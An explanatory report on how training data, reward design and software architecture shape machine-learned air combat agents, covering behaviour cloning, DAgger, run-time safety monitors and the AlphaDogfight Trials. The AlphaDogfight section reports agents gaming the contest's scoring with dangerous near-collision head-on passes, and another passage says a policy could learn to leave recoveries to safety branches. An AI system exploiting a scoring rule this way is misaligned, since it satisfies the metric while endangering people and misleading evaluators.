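# How training data and software design affect machine-learned air combat behaviour, and how to find the faults before flight

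## How combat behaviour is learned and put into an aircraft

Air combat software decides where an aircraft should point, how fast it should fly and, in some designs, when it should switch on its radar or launch a missile. Traditionally, engineers interviewed experienced pilots, built a conceptual model from the answers and programmed the model as a script of rules. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, call this process laborious and warn that knowledge can be lost between the steps. Many developers now have a computer derive the behaviour instead, from data or from practice in a simulator. The result is called a policy, which takes in what the aircraft senses and outputs an action. A policy together with the software that runs it, in a simulator or an aircraft, is called an agent.

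The best-known early agents came from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Eight companies built agents for simulated close-range fights, and in 2020 the winning agent beat an expert human pilot. Live flight followed in December 2022, when developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

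Most of these policies are neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights. Gorton and colleagues found neural networks in three quarters of the 24 groups of studies they surveyed. Several of the networks had two inner layers of 256 nodes each, with 65,536 weights connecting the two layers. No single weight corresponds to a tactic that a reviewer could read and object to. To judge a policy before flight, reviewers must therefore examine what shaped its weights, and then how it behaves.

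### Three ways of learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each moment of a recording becomes a training example that pairs the situation with the pilot's action. Training adjusts the policy's weights to minimise the total difference between its actions and the pilot's.

In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) used behaviour cloning to train networks to fly the pop-up attack, in which an aircraft approaches a ground target at low altitude, climbs, rolls and then dives at it. A Brazilian Air Force pilot flew the attack 30 times in an F-16 simulator, always from the same starting point. Each recording has 39 frames, for a total of 1,170. The networks received inputs such as altitude, attitude and distance to the target, and produced pitch,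 roll and throttle commands.

The known weakness of behaviour cloning is drift. A small error puts the aircraft in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where the policy's next action is a little worse and takes the aircraft further from the recorded situations. More recordings reduce the risk, as does DAgger, a method that collects the expert's choice of the right action for the unfamiliar situations the policy reached, adds these answers to the data and retrains the policy.

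Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The policy acts in a simulator, the simulator moves on to the next situation, and the training software issues a reward, a number that measures how well the policy is doing. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. The designers specify what earns reward, not which manoeuvres to fly, so the resulting policy flies in whatever way earned a lot of reward in that simulator against the opponents used in training.

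Dantas and colleagues applied this to a fight of two F-16s against two, beyond visual range, where opponents can detect each other only through sensors. The aircraft start head-on at 25,000 feet, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart, and stay at that altitude. For every pair of opposing aircraft, the main part of the reward compares the angle by which the enemy's nose points away from the friendly aircraft with the angle by which the friendly nose points away from the enemy.

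reward = average over all pairs of (enemy's angle off − own angle off) ÷ 180°

The first reward term gives a pair of opposing aircraft a score of 1 when the friendly aircraft points straight at an enemy flying directly away, and 0 when the two face each other. A second term adds reward for a speed advantage over the nearest opponent when the angle is already favourable. Neither term includes missile hits, and the paper lists a probability-of-kill term as future work. The policy learned to gain an advantageous position, which pilots value because it tends to lead to a kill.

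Training also depends on chance. It begins from random weights, random starting distances and partly random actions, all fixed for one training run by a number called the seed. The Brazilian team trained each of its four algorithms with five seeds, for 500,000 steps each. The slowest algorithm took under seven hours on average, so repeating a run in a simulator of this kind takes little time.

Supervised models usually assess the situation rather than fly the aircraft. They learn from labelled examples to judge, for instance, whether an infrared image shows a fighter or whether a missile launched now would probably reach its target. Dantas and colleagues describe models that estimate a missile's engagement zone and its probability of kill, and others that advise on when to launch. Behaviour cloning uses the same mathematics, but its output moves the aircraft and so changes its next input.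 A recognition model can do harm only if a pilot or policy acts on its answer, and a policy trained on correct target labels may not respond sensibly to wrong ones.

### One decision, from sensor to control surface

In April 2026 the X-62A flew intercepts in which an agent used live infrared data (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The target was a T-38 training jet, and the sensor was in a pod under the X-62A (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works Advances Sensor Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). The pod first detects heat, and software then turns the detections into a track of one object. If a learned recogniser does part of that work, the labelled images used to train it are the first training data to influence the agent's decision.

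Other software then assembles the observation, the list of numbers that the policy receives, and designers must choose what to include. Dantas and colleagues used only relative angles, distances and speed differences, so their policy behaves the same wherever the fight takes place, but it cannot take account of a border or a mountain. They also gave both friendly aircraft one shared picture of the whole scene, which a real formation would have only while its datalink worked. The source of the numbers matters as much as the selection. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A had no real-world sensors at the time, so its agents worked from cleaner information than a combat aircraft would have. The April 2026 flights began to close that gap.

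Next, the policy turns the observation into an action, and the data and the reward affect behaviour at this step. Designers also choose the form of the action. The Brazilian two-against-two policy commands a heading and an airspeed and holds them for about five seconds, which stops it from oscillating between manoeuvres. In that time, two jets closing at a combined 1,000 knots get about 1.4 nautical miles closer. The policy for the cloned pop-up attack produces the stick and throttle commands itself, which leaves less for conventional software to do.

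The autopilot and flight control system carry out the action. On the X-62A, a Lockheed Martin module passes the aircraft's state to the experimental software and translates the commands that come back. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the module converts a commanded load factor (how many g the aircraft should pull) into a pitch rate but passes a commanded roll rate straight through, and lower layers work out how far to deflect the elevator, ailerons and rudder. These steps take time, so the designers of a training simulator have to decide how faithfully to reproduce the delay. A policy trained on a simulated aircraft that responds instantly will mistime its manoeuvres on a real one.

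Alongside the chain sits a run-time monitor, separate and simpler software that takes control when the agent nears a safety limit. The one that Singletary and colleagues flew takes control gradually. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn, and computes the smallest margin that would remain to any limit. It then mixes two commands:

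command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's or agent's command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the monitor changes nothing. λ rises as the margin shrinks and reaches 1 at the boundary, where only the backup command gets through. The proof that this keeps the aircraft within its limits holds for a model that treats the aircraft as a point mass in still air with zero angle of attack. That model allows no overshoot of the g limit, but in flight the real jet overshot it by fractions of a g. In those flights, in September 2024, the monitor supervised a human pilot rather than an AI agent, and the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits.

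The monitor's limits were g, altitude and position. A monitor of this kind will not stop an agent from flying into the range of an enemy missile if the aircraft stays within those limits. Near a limit, the aircraft also stops doing what the policy commanded, and if the policy was trained without the monitor, its training never included that situation.

### Behaviour trees

A learned policy rarely has to run the whole aircraft. Many combat simulators already contain a hand-written decision structure called a behaviour tree, a technique that spread from computer games in the 2000s. Software runs through the tree from the root many times a second. The ends of the branches are actions, such as "turn towards the target", and conditions, such as "the target is within range". The nodes above them set the order. A sequence works through its branches until one fails, a fallback tries its branches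 until one succeeds, and a parallel node runs several at once. In Gorton and colleagues' example of an intercept from behind, a parallel node at the root runs branches that match the target's speed, match its altitude and steer the aircraft. The steering branch works through a series of subgoals.

Every node in a behaviour tree reports one of three results to the node above it: success, failure or still running. Because that interface never changes, an engineer can replace one branch with something else, including a neural network. Dantas and colleagues replaced only the engagement node with a neural network policy and left the hand-written branches for collision avoidance, reaction to threats, return to base, patrol and formation flight unchanged. They argue that this kept the system inspectable, and that the approach suits any machine that already has a working rule-based controller.

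This arrangement narrows the evaluator's task, because the policy needs testing only in situations where the tree gives it control. But the handover between the policy and the other branches needs its own tests. In the Brazilian training, an engagement ended as soon as a higher-priority branch took over, so no reward depended on the state in which the policy left the aircraft. A policy could therefore learn to fly habitually into positions from which the collision-avoidance branch has to recover the aircraft, and it would lose only the reward it might have earned afterwards.

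Some designs also use learning for the upper level. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent in which a learned selector switches between several learned policies during a fight. Against each opponent, the agent won at least as often as the best of those policies did alone, and against many of them it won significantly more often. However, there is no written condition that explains why the agent switched when it did.

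### What sensitivity means

Developers could have made each choice in this process differently. Sensitivity is how much the behaviour changes when one element of the data or design changes and the rest stays fixed.

Dantas and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a pilot's commands in a pop-up attack. They trained each type of network with 16 inputs and with only the seven that instruments report directly, which leaves out velocities and accelerations. They measured how much of the variation in the commands each network reproduced, where 1 means all of it. With fewer inputs, the score of a plain network, which works from a single moment, fell from 0.73 to 0.32. The score of a network with a memory of the last few moments fell from 0.97 to 0.67. The spread between random seeds was never more than 0.07, so chance does not explain these drops. By this measure, the network with memory is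 less sensitive to losing inputs. But the average error rose by almost the same amount in both, from about 2.0 to 8.9 for the plain network and from 1.7 to 8.7 for the one with memory. Because the comparison depends on the measure, an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

Sensitivity, as the term is used here, causes trouble even when every component works and nobody interferes, because there were too few recordings or the reward left something out. It is separate from hardware failure, such as a dead sensor or a stuck actuator, and from deliberate attack, in which somebody tampers with the training data or crafts a signal to fool a network. Defence against such an attack depends on what the attacker can reach. An enemy's ordinary manoeuvres, however cunning, count as normal use. These categories can overlap. A velocity estimate may be lost through a fault or jamming, for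 example, but how badly the policy then flies still depends on how it was trained.

### What flies in late 2026

The X-62A remains the main research aircraft. It carries test pilots who can disengage the agent, including in a programme that trains agents to evade missiles (*Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, The Aviationist, 2026). Its next upgrade is due to add a radar. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the VENOM programme has converted a group of standard F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that one was flying under an agent's control, with a switch that returns control to the pilot and no change to the jet's core software. DARPA's AIR programme will use these aircraft to test several agents together, aiming for beyond-visual-range combat.

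Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the US Air Force's uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, are closer to service. *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) describes the two designs. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, which uses Collins Aerospace's Sidekick mission software, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A, which uses Shield AI's Hivemind. Mission software works out how to carry out a pilot's broad instruction, while separate flight software handles take-off, landing and keeping to a planned path. *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) explains that both mission packages follow a government-owned standard intended to let the Air Force move software from one airframe to another. A policy may therefore one day fly in an aircraft whose responses were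 not part of its training.

*FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two of the Anduril jets flew coordinated beyond-visual-range manoeuvres under Hivemind on 26 October 2026. Both designs have fired a missile and are on order for production, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), which also notes similar firings by Turkey's Kızılelma and Australia's MQ-28. Britain has unveiled its own programme, Storm Fighter. A missile firing does not show that a learned policy flew the aircraft, since hand-written software can also fly an aircraft and fire a missile.

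Public sources rarely disclose which parts of these systems are learned. One exception is Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, which states that the company used extensive reinforcement learning in its dogfighting work on the X-62A. For the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's announcement mentions only "algorithms", and neither it nor the magazine's report identifies any learned component in Sidekick or Hivemind. Either package could be mostly hand-written rules or mostly learned.

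## Listing the operating conditions and defining failure

A test can reveal a wrong decision only if somebody has already specified which decisions are wrong and in which situations the behaviour has to work. Evaluators therefore start by listing the operating conditions and defining failure. The operating conditions are the range of situations in which the developers intend the aircraft to use the behaviour. They include how many aircraft take part, how far apart and at what altitude they start, which weapons they carry, how well each side can track the other, and what the rules of engagement (the orders on when a pilot may fire) allow.

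The list of operating conditions for a conventional aircraft can be short. Engineers give a range of altitudes, speeds and weather. Performance changes smoothly within that range, and engineers can use physics to predict where exceptions will occur, such as near the speed of sound. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that learned software is often less regular. A small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, and the software may perform unacceptably in scattered situations in the middle of the range, with no theory to predict where. Testers therefore cannot assume that software that works at the extremes also works in between.

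Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that the possible combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and actions are too many and too varied for testers to cover even a representative sample. Drawing such a sample would require knowing how often each situation will occur in use, and nobody knows that for a future war. A written list of operating conditions at least makes the choice of tests deliberate, and anyone can later compare it with the training data to see which conditions are missing from the data.

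### Ineffective and dangerous decisions

An ineffective decision sets back the mission, for example when the agent loses the engagement, burns the fuel it needed to get home or launches a missile from too far away. A dangerous decision harms someone or something that the agent must not harm however the fight goes. The aircraft might collide with another, fire on a friendly one or break a rule of engagement. Commanders can accept more of one kind of ineffective decision to reduce another, such as more wasted missiles for fewer lost fights. They need a separate limit on dangerous decisions that stays fixed however many more fights the agent wins.

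US policy on autonomous weapons already contains requirements of the second kind. According to the Department of Defense's summary of its Directive 3000.09, such a weapon must avoid unintended engagements. It must also finish an engagement within the time its commander intended or, if it can't, break off or obtain new orders. An agent that chases a retreating enemy long after that time can fail this requirement even if it wins the fight.

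Testers can check a definition of failure such as "came within 500 feet of another aircraft" or "fired before identifying the target" against the recording of a flight. "As good as a human pilot" is too ambiguous to use. According to the department's guidebook, it could mean as good as the best human or the average one, at peak or on average, or merely less likely to do badly.

Sparrow and colleagues separate errors in perceiving the situation from errors in reasoning about it and in selecting an action. Suppose an agent shoots at a friendly jet. If the recognition software labelled the jet hostile, the policy may have responded properly to that label, in which case retraining it would not fix the fault. If the jet was correctly labelled friendly, the fault lies in the policy or in the software between the recognition system and the policy. Both cases count as dangerous failures, but to tell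 them apart, testers need a record of what the policy received as well as what the aircraft did.

Developers often reduce all of this to one score so that they can easily rank agents. The AlphaDogfight Trials are the best-documented public example of the behaviour such a score can reward.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the trials were meant to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could quickly learn basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard moves of close combat between two aircraft. The teams, which ranged from a four-person firm to large defence contractors, had less than a year to prepare. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), by DeMay, White and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the events, which the laboratory ran on a simulator it had built. In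 the first two trials the teams fought the laboratory's own agents, some of which had learned by self-play (practice against copies of themselves). In the finals, on 18–20 August 2020, the teams fought the laboratory's agents again on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day the best four played a knockout with 20 fights to a match. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Its agent then faced an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew in a virtual reality headset.

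The simulator modelled an F-16 using JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics program. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the paper on Lockheed Martin's runner-up, gives the rules in detail. An agent set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. It received its opponent's position, velocity and attitude without sensor error. The laboratory tried to give the human pilot matching information through aids including a distance gauge and an enlarged image of the enemy aircraft.

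Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone extending from its nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

Damage was 1 unit per second at a range of 500 feet, half a unit per second at 1,750 feet, and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it descended below an altitude of 1,000 feet, known as the hard deck. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

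The formula ignores the direction of the attack. A shot from dead ahead earns as much as one from behind, where the target cannot shoot back. The rules in the Lockheed Martin paper also include no penalty for a collision. Heron's agent turned straight at its opponent, kept its gun on it during the approach and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). Human pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not attack each other head-on. The distance prevents accidents and reflects a risk of real combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

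An agent that keeps scoring damage for as long as the formula allows can hardly avoid a near miss. Fortune (2020) reported that the simulated jets exceeded 500 miles per hour and pulled 9 g. Two jets that meet head-on at 500 miles per hour each cross the whole scoring zone in about 1.7 seconds. At its inner edge they are a third of a second from meeting, and even a 9 g turn moves an aircraft only about 17 feet sideways in that time.

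Heron's agent won all five fights against Banger, the human pilot, who never fired a shot. DeMay and colleagues attribute the result to quick kills at the merge, when the two aircraft pass each other. In the fifth fight, Banger survived the early merges by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight.

The scoring also counted a win the same way whether the winner had shot well or the loser had flown through the hard deck. Lockheed Martin's team tested 13 versions of its agent in 300 fights each and ranked them by wins minus losses. One version scored 119 and never broke the hard deck. The same agent with one more day of training scored 126 but broke it three times. Three cases in 300 may be chance, but anyone choosing between those two by score alone would have picked the one that broke the hard deck. The version the company entered scored 134 and had no such losses, although the ranking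 method didn't ensure that.

### Skill, or fit to the rules?

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the agent had shown "amazing dogfighting skill" in "this limited environment". Programme slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, make the bolder claim that the competition "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat".

The evidence that the agents were skilled is good. Over the three days, Heron's agent scored 213 kills against other agents and lost 16 times. Those opponents had the same exact information and played by the same rules, so neither can explain its lead. The fifth fight against Banger showed that the agent could win when the quick kill failed. By the final, most teams had agents that could fly attacking, neutral and defensive manoeuvres using the aircraft's basic controls.

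The argument that the agent won because it fitted the contest's rules starts with what the contest left out. In *Welcome to the future of air combat*, Hunt points out that there were no missiles, radars, wingmen, fuel worries or rules of engagement, and that the agent always knew its opponent's exact position. The agent only had to fly the next five to ten seconds well, and Hunt thinks that flying this way would almost surely lose a real fight among several aircraft. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast called the agent's aim "superhuman", but noted that no pilot in a real theatre has perfect information about both aircraft. Even Heron's representative told Sandboxx that the set-up had put the human at a disadvantage (*AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*).

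Lockheed Martin's agent, built by a different team with a different design, also took aggressive head-on shots and beat a weapons instructor graduate 5–0. When two teams arrive separately at the same tactic, the rules they share are a likely cause. The human pilot, by contrast, had trained for real flight, where collisions kill. After four losses, the pilot said that "the kind of standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working", according to Verdict.

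The two readings concern different operating conditions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The result is strong evidence about gun duels between two aircraft with exact information and no penalty for collision, but very weak evidence about any other fight. A rematch with head-on shots banned and some error added to the opponent's reported position would show how much of the 5–0 margin came from the rules.

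Whether the head-on attack is a fault also depends on the operating conditions and definition of failure the evaluator has written down. Under the contest's rules, a pass at 100 feet was a good decision. In a training flight against a crewed jet, it would be dangerous. In wartime, a commander might accept it from an uncrewed aircraft. The writer Peter Singer suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that such aircraft could be sacrificed to draw fire away from human pilots. The manoeuvre is the same in all three cases, so the evaluator cannot tell from watching it alone whether it is a fault.

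### Seven AI pilots on 11 measures

The US Air Force Research Laboratory used a richer scorecard in its Not So Grand Challenge programme. The programme sought computer opponents for training human pilots, because expert human opponents are scarce and scripted ones become predictable. Aptima, a research company, led the work and summarised the results in *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot*. Freeman, Watz and Bennett presented the work in *Assessing & Selecting AI Pilots for Tactical and Training Skill* at a NATO modelling and simulation symposium in 2020.

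Over two years, the companies developed seven AI pilots and flew them in simulation through more than 70 scenarios, which differed in the aircraft's relative positions, weapon loads, fuel and other constraints. The researchers scored each AI pilot on 11 measures. These included kills compared with losses, management of fuel and weapons, and fratricide, meaning fire on one's own side. They also included how long the aircraft stayed within lethal range of an opponent's weapons, since a count of wins doesn't reflect this exposure when the opponent misses.

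No AI pilot was best in every scenario, and each was good at some tactics and poor at others. A ranking from one scenario would therefore have misled anyone who planned to use the winner in another. Averaging the 11 measures could also hide a serious fault, such as firing on friendly aircraft. If each measure ran from 0 to 100 and counted equally, an AI pilot whose fratricide score fell from 100 to 45 could keep the same average by gaining 5.5 points on each of the other ten.

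Aptima saw the uneven results as an opportunity and proposed software that would choose the most suitable AI pilot for each scenario, or even switch pilots during one. Its example rule picks the AI pilot that kills most often when the human opponent turns away and is low on fuel. That is reasonable for a training simulator, but in a real aircraft the rule would again reduce performance to a single score, because it selects on kills without counting fratricide. The software would first have to exclude every policy that exceeds a limit on dangerous decisions, then compare the rest on effectiveness.

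### Measuring coverage

Once the operating conditions are on paper, evaluators can count how many of them a set of training data or tests contains. This share is the coverage. Take an invented list of five conditions with four levels each:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Number of opponents | 1; 2; 3; 4 |
| Starting position | behind the opponent; head-on; side-on; in front of the opponent |
| Altitude | 5,000; 15,000; 25,000; 35,000 feet |
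| Information on the opponent's position | exact; with errors; intermittent; none |
| Rules of engagement | free to fire; identify first; fire only if attacked; do not fire |

Five conditions with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. A fast simulator may be able to run them all, but recorded flights will rarely include every one, and each further condition with four levels multiplies the number by four. Evaluators can instead count pairs of levels from two different conditions, such as "5,000 feet with intermittent information". There are ten ways to choose two of the five conditions, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, which makes 160 pairs. If the data contain 120 of them, the pairwise coverage is 120 ÷ 160, or 75%.

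The count is useful mainly for its list of 40 missing pairs, which developers can use to decide what to record or simulate next. The percentage can mislead because it does not depend on which pairs are missing. Leaving out every example of "identify first" and "do not fire" removes only 32 pairs, so a data set with 75% coverage may contain no example of the two rules that an overeager agent is most likely to break.

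Tests that cover every pair of levels can still miss faults. Each engagement contains ten pairs, so 16 carefully chosen engagements can include all 160, but they include only a quarter of the 640 possible combinations of three levels. A policy that goes wrong only at low altitude, with intermittent information, against four opponents could easily pass. Pairwise coverage also does not measure behaviour between the chosen levels, for example at 20,000 feet. The Department of Defense warns that test plans of this kind, called covering arrays, may not be enough to describe the range of behaviour of software whose output can change abruptly. It recommends assessing average and worst-case performance separately, and actively searching for the worst cases.

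A pair also counts as covered after one brief appearance, even if the pilot or agent in the recording did the wrong thing. Matching the data to how often each situation occurs in service is not enough either. Many military systems have to work in very rare events, and the Department of Defense notes that statistically representative data can be counterproductive in such cases. An agent trained on ordinary patrols in their true proportions would have almost no examples of the combat for which the air force bought it.

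The largest gap is any condition missing from the list. Every AlphaDogfight engagement pitted two aircraft against each other. An evaluator who took the operating conditions from that contest could reach 100% coverage without including a friendly aircraft in any test, and those tests could not reveal fratricide.

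## Checking recorded pilot demonstrations

Pilots who demonstrate a manoeuvre for a computer usually fly it well, so the recordings show many good approaches and few recoveries from bad ones. A coverage count may not reveal this gap. Because a cloned policy tends to drift away from the recorded situations, an evaluator has to check what the recordings lack and whether the policy still performs adequately after leaving the recorded path.

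### How a small error grows

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a flight of T decisions, in which each bad step costs at most 1. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the situations in the pilot's own flights, that the copy chooses a different action from the pilot. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the copy would make about εT mistakes per flight. But each action changes the next situation, so only a much weaker guarantee holds:

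extra cost compared with the pilot ≤ εT²

If ε = 0.001 and T = 600 (one minute of flight at ten decisions a second), εT is 0.6 and εT² is 360. In the worst case, a copy that agrees with the pilot 99.9% of the time on the recorded flights could therefore do the wrong thing for more than half of its own flight.

The square comes from mistakes that the copy never recovers from. If the copy has a 0.001 chance of a first mistake at every step and loses every step from then on, it goes wrong in 45% of flights and loses about 149 of the 600 steps on average. The average loss reaches the full 360 steps when the errors cluster at the start. A copy that errs only in its first decision, with probability 0.6, also has an average error of 0.001, but it loses all 600 steps whenever it errs. Evaluators should therefore look at when the errors occur as well as at their average.

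Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw the effect in two computer games. In a kart-racing game, a person steered around a track floating in space, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering from the screen image. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports that the controller fell off the track three or four times a lap. More laps of expert driving did not help, because most of them were alike. The usual causes did not explain the falls, since the controller was capable of representing the steering and its error on data withheld from training was close to its error in training.

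In the other game, Super Mario Bros., the copy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached them, so the data contained no example of what to do right next to one.

### Asking the pilot for corrections

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to supply the missing examples. Developers run the copy, have the expert correct it in the situations it reached, retrain it, and repeat. In the kart game, each round used one lap of about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the copy no longer fell off the track.

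The guarantee also improves, as long as mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the largest penalty that one wrong action can add if the expert flies the rest of the way. The total added penalty is then at most uεT, where ε now measures the error in situations that the policy itself reaches. With u = 5, the bound in the 600-step example falls from 360 to 3. In combat, one wrong action may lose the fight or crash the aircraft, in which case u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

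Bagnell also describes a drone that learned in this way to fly between forest trees by copying a pilot's sideways commands. It did nearly as well as the pilot. In a typical crash, it dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Corrections cannot make up for information that the policy does not receive, such as the position of a tree that is out of view.

DAgger remains a standard method in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), and *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier project that adapted it to an aeroplane. It is hard to use in air combat because a half-trained policy has to fly the aircraft, which confines the early rounds to a simulator, and a pilot has to judge the right stick movement for an aircraft that the policy is flying badly.

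### Are longer flights harder to copy?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, disputed that plain behaviour cloning must get worse as the task gets longer. They trained the copy with the logarithmic loss, a penalty that rises steeply as the copy gives a lower probability to the action the expert took. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

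shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × log(2N ÷ δ) ÷ n

In this formula, which does not contain T, R is the most reward a whole flight can earn, N is the number of policies training can choose from, and n is the number of recorded flights.

The proof compares whole flights instead of single decisions. The copy and the expert face the same situations until the copy first chooses a different action. The probability that their actions differ at least once during a flight is therefore the same whichever of them is flying, so the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it.

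T stays out of the formula only under three conditions. First, the total reward must have a fixed limit, such as one point for hitting the target. If every step earns reward, R grows with T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T, which is still better than growing with the square of T. Second, one of the available policies must act exactly as the expert does. Third, the policy must use the same network at every time step, or N grows with T. Most neural network policies meet this last condition. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with T, but the expert was a trained policy and not a person.

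Human pilots fit these conditions less well. They vary what they do, and for such experts the guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of flights. They also use information the policy may never receive, such as the view outside or a radio call, so perhaps no available policy can act as they do. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a strong dependence on length where the copy could not represent its expert, and suggests this mismatch may matter more than a shortage of recordings.

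A copy can match a pilot's button presses exactly, but it can only approximate stick positions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that a copy therefore cannot achieve low error by the measure used in Foster and colleagues' proof. They proved that if the copy is a smooth function of the current situation alone, its error in use can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out this exponential growth.

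*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two ways around the result for stable systems. The policy can issue a short sequence of actions at a time, or the expert's recordings can spread widely enough around the normal path that even plain behaviour cloning works.

Results in robotics support the pessimists, at least for plain cloning. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), a policy that copied one action at a time succeeded in an average of 0.5% of runs across 51 robot manipulation tasks. The best of five modified versions succeeded in 9.8%. An aircraft with a good autopilot may tolerate errors better than these robots, but an evaluator should still presume that length matters for a policy that moves the stick. A policy that picks from a short list of manoeuvres is closer to the case in which Foster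 and colleagues found that length does not matter.

### Thirty pop-up attacks

Dantas and colleagues cloned 30 pop-up attacks, all flown by one pilot from one starting point. Such a small set of demonstrations limits what the study can establish. The researchers trained and tuned their networks on 21 flights and tested them on the other nine. They used a plain feedforward network and two types of network with memory, the LSTM and the simpler GRU. Both types with memory received five successive frames at a time.

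The main score was R², the share of the variation in the pilot's commands that a network reproduces. Without the nine derived variables (velocities and accelerations), the feedforward network lost more than half of its R² and the GRU less than a third. The GRU probably lost less because it receives several successive positions, from which it can roughly infer rates of change. The difference matters because an aircraft has to estimate the derived variables, and the estimates may be poor or missing.

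The scores are averages over three commands, and the networks copied some commands better than others. The GRU followed roll most accurately. It tended to underestimate the size of pitch movements where the pilot's inputs varied most, and its throttle errors came mainly at abrupt changes. Pulling too weakly is a minor fault in a climb but a serious one in a dive towards the ground.

Because they had so few flights, Dantas and colleagues also generated artificial ones. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each example into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. The network can then generate new flights from new numbers. They smoothed these flights, had experts review them, and added between 7 and 150 to the training data. The table gives R² on the test flights.

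| Network and inputs | No synthetic flights | 15 added | 150 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, 7 inputs | 0.323 | 0.312 | 0.439 |
| GRU, 7 inputs | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.681 |
| Feedforward, 16 inputs | 0.726 | 0.616 | 0.397 |
| GRU, 16 inputs | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.937 |

The feedforward network with seven inputs improved the most, reaching 0.455 with 60 synthetic flights, although its average error in the commands rose slightly. The GRU with seven inputs hardly changed. With all 16 inputs, every network got steadily worse as the researchers added synthetic flights. They conclude that synthetic flights help only where real information is missing and otherwise introduce a mismatch with the real data.

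Expert review did not prevent the damage, so a synthetic flight that looks right to a pilot may still be bad training material. The synthetic flights also could not add much variety to the policy's training data, because a generator trained on one pilot's attacks from one starting point produces variations on those attacks. A developer who reported 180 demonstrations instead of 30 would overstate the evidence.

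One pilot flew every attack, so the scores cannot separate the tactic from that pilot's habits. If the pilot always rolls a little late, a network that does the same gets full marks. Every flight started from the same place, so the scores don't show whether the policy can attack from another direction, altitude or speed, or after a poor climb. The fixed start also means that the distance to the target nearly indicates how far the manoeuvre has progressed, so the network could learn to roll at a set distance whatever the aircraft is doing. *Autonomous Pop-Up Attack Maneuver Using Imitation Learning* (Dantas, 2024) describes an earlier version whose inputs even included latitude and longitude.

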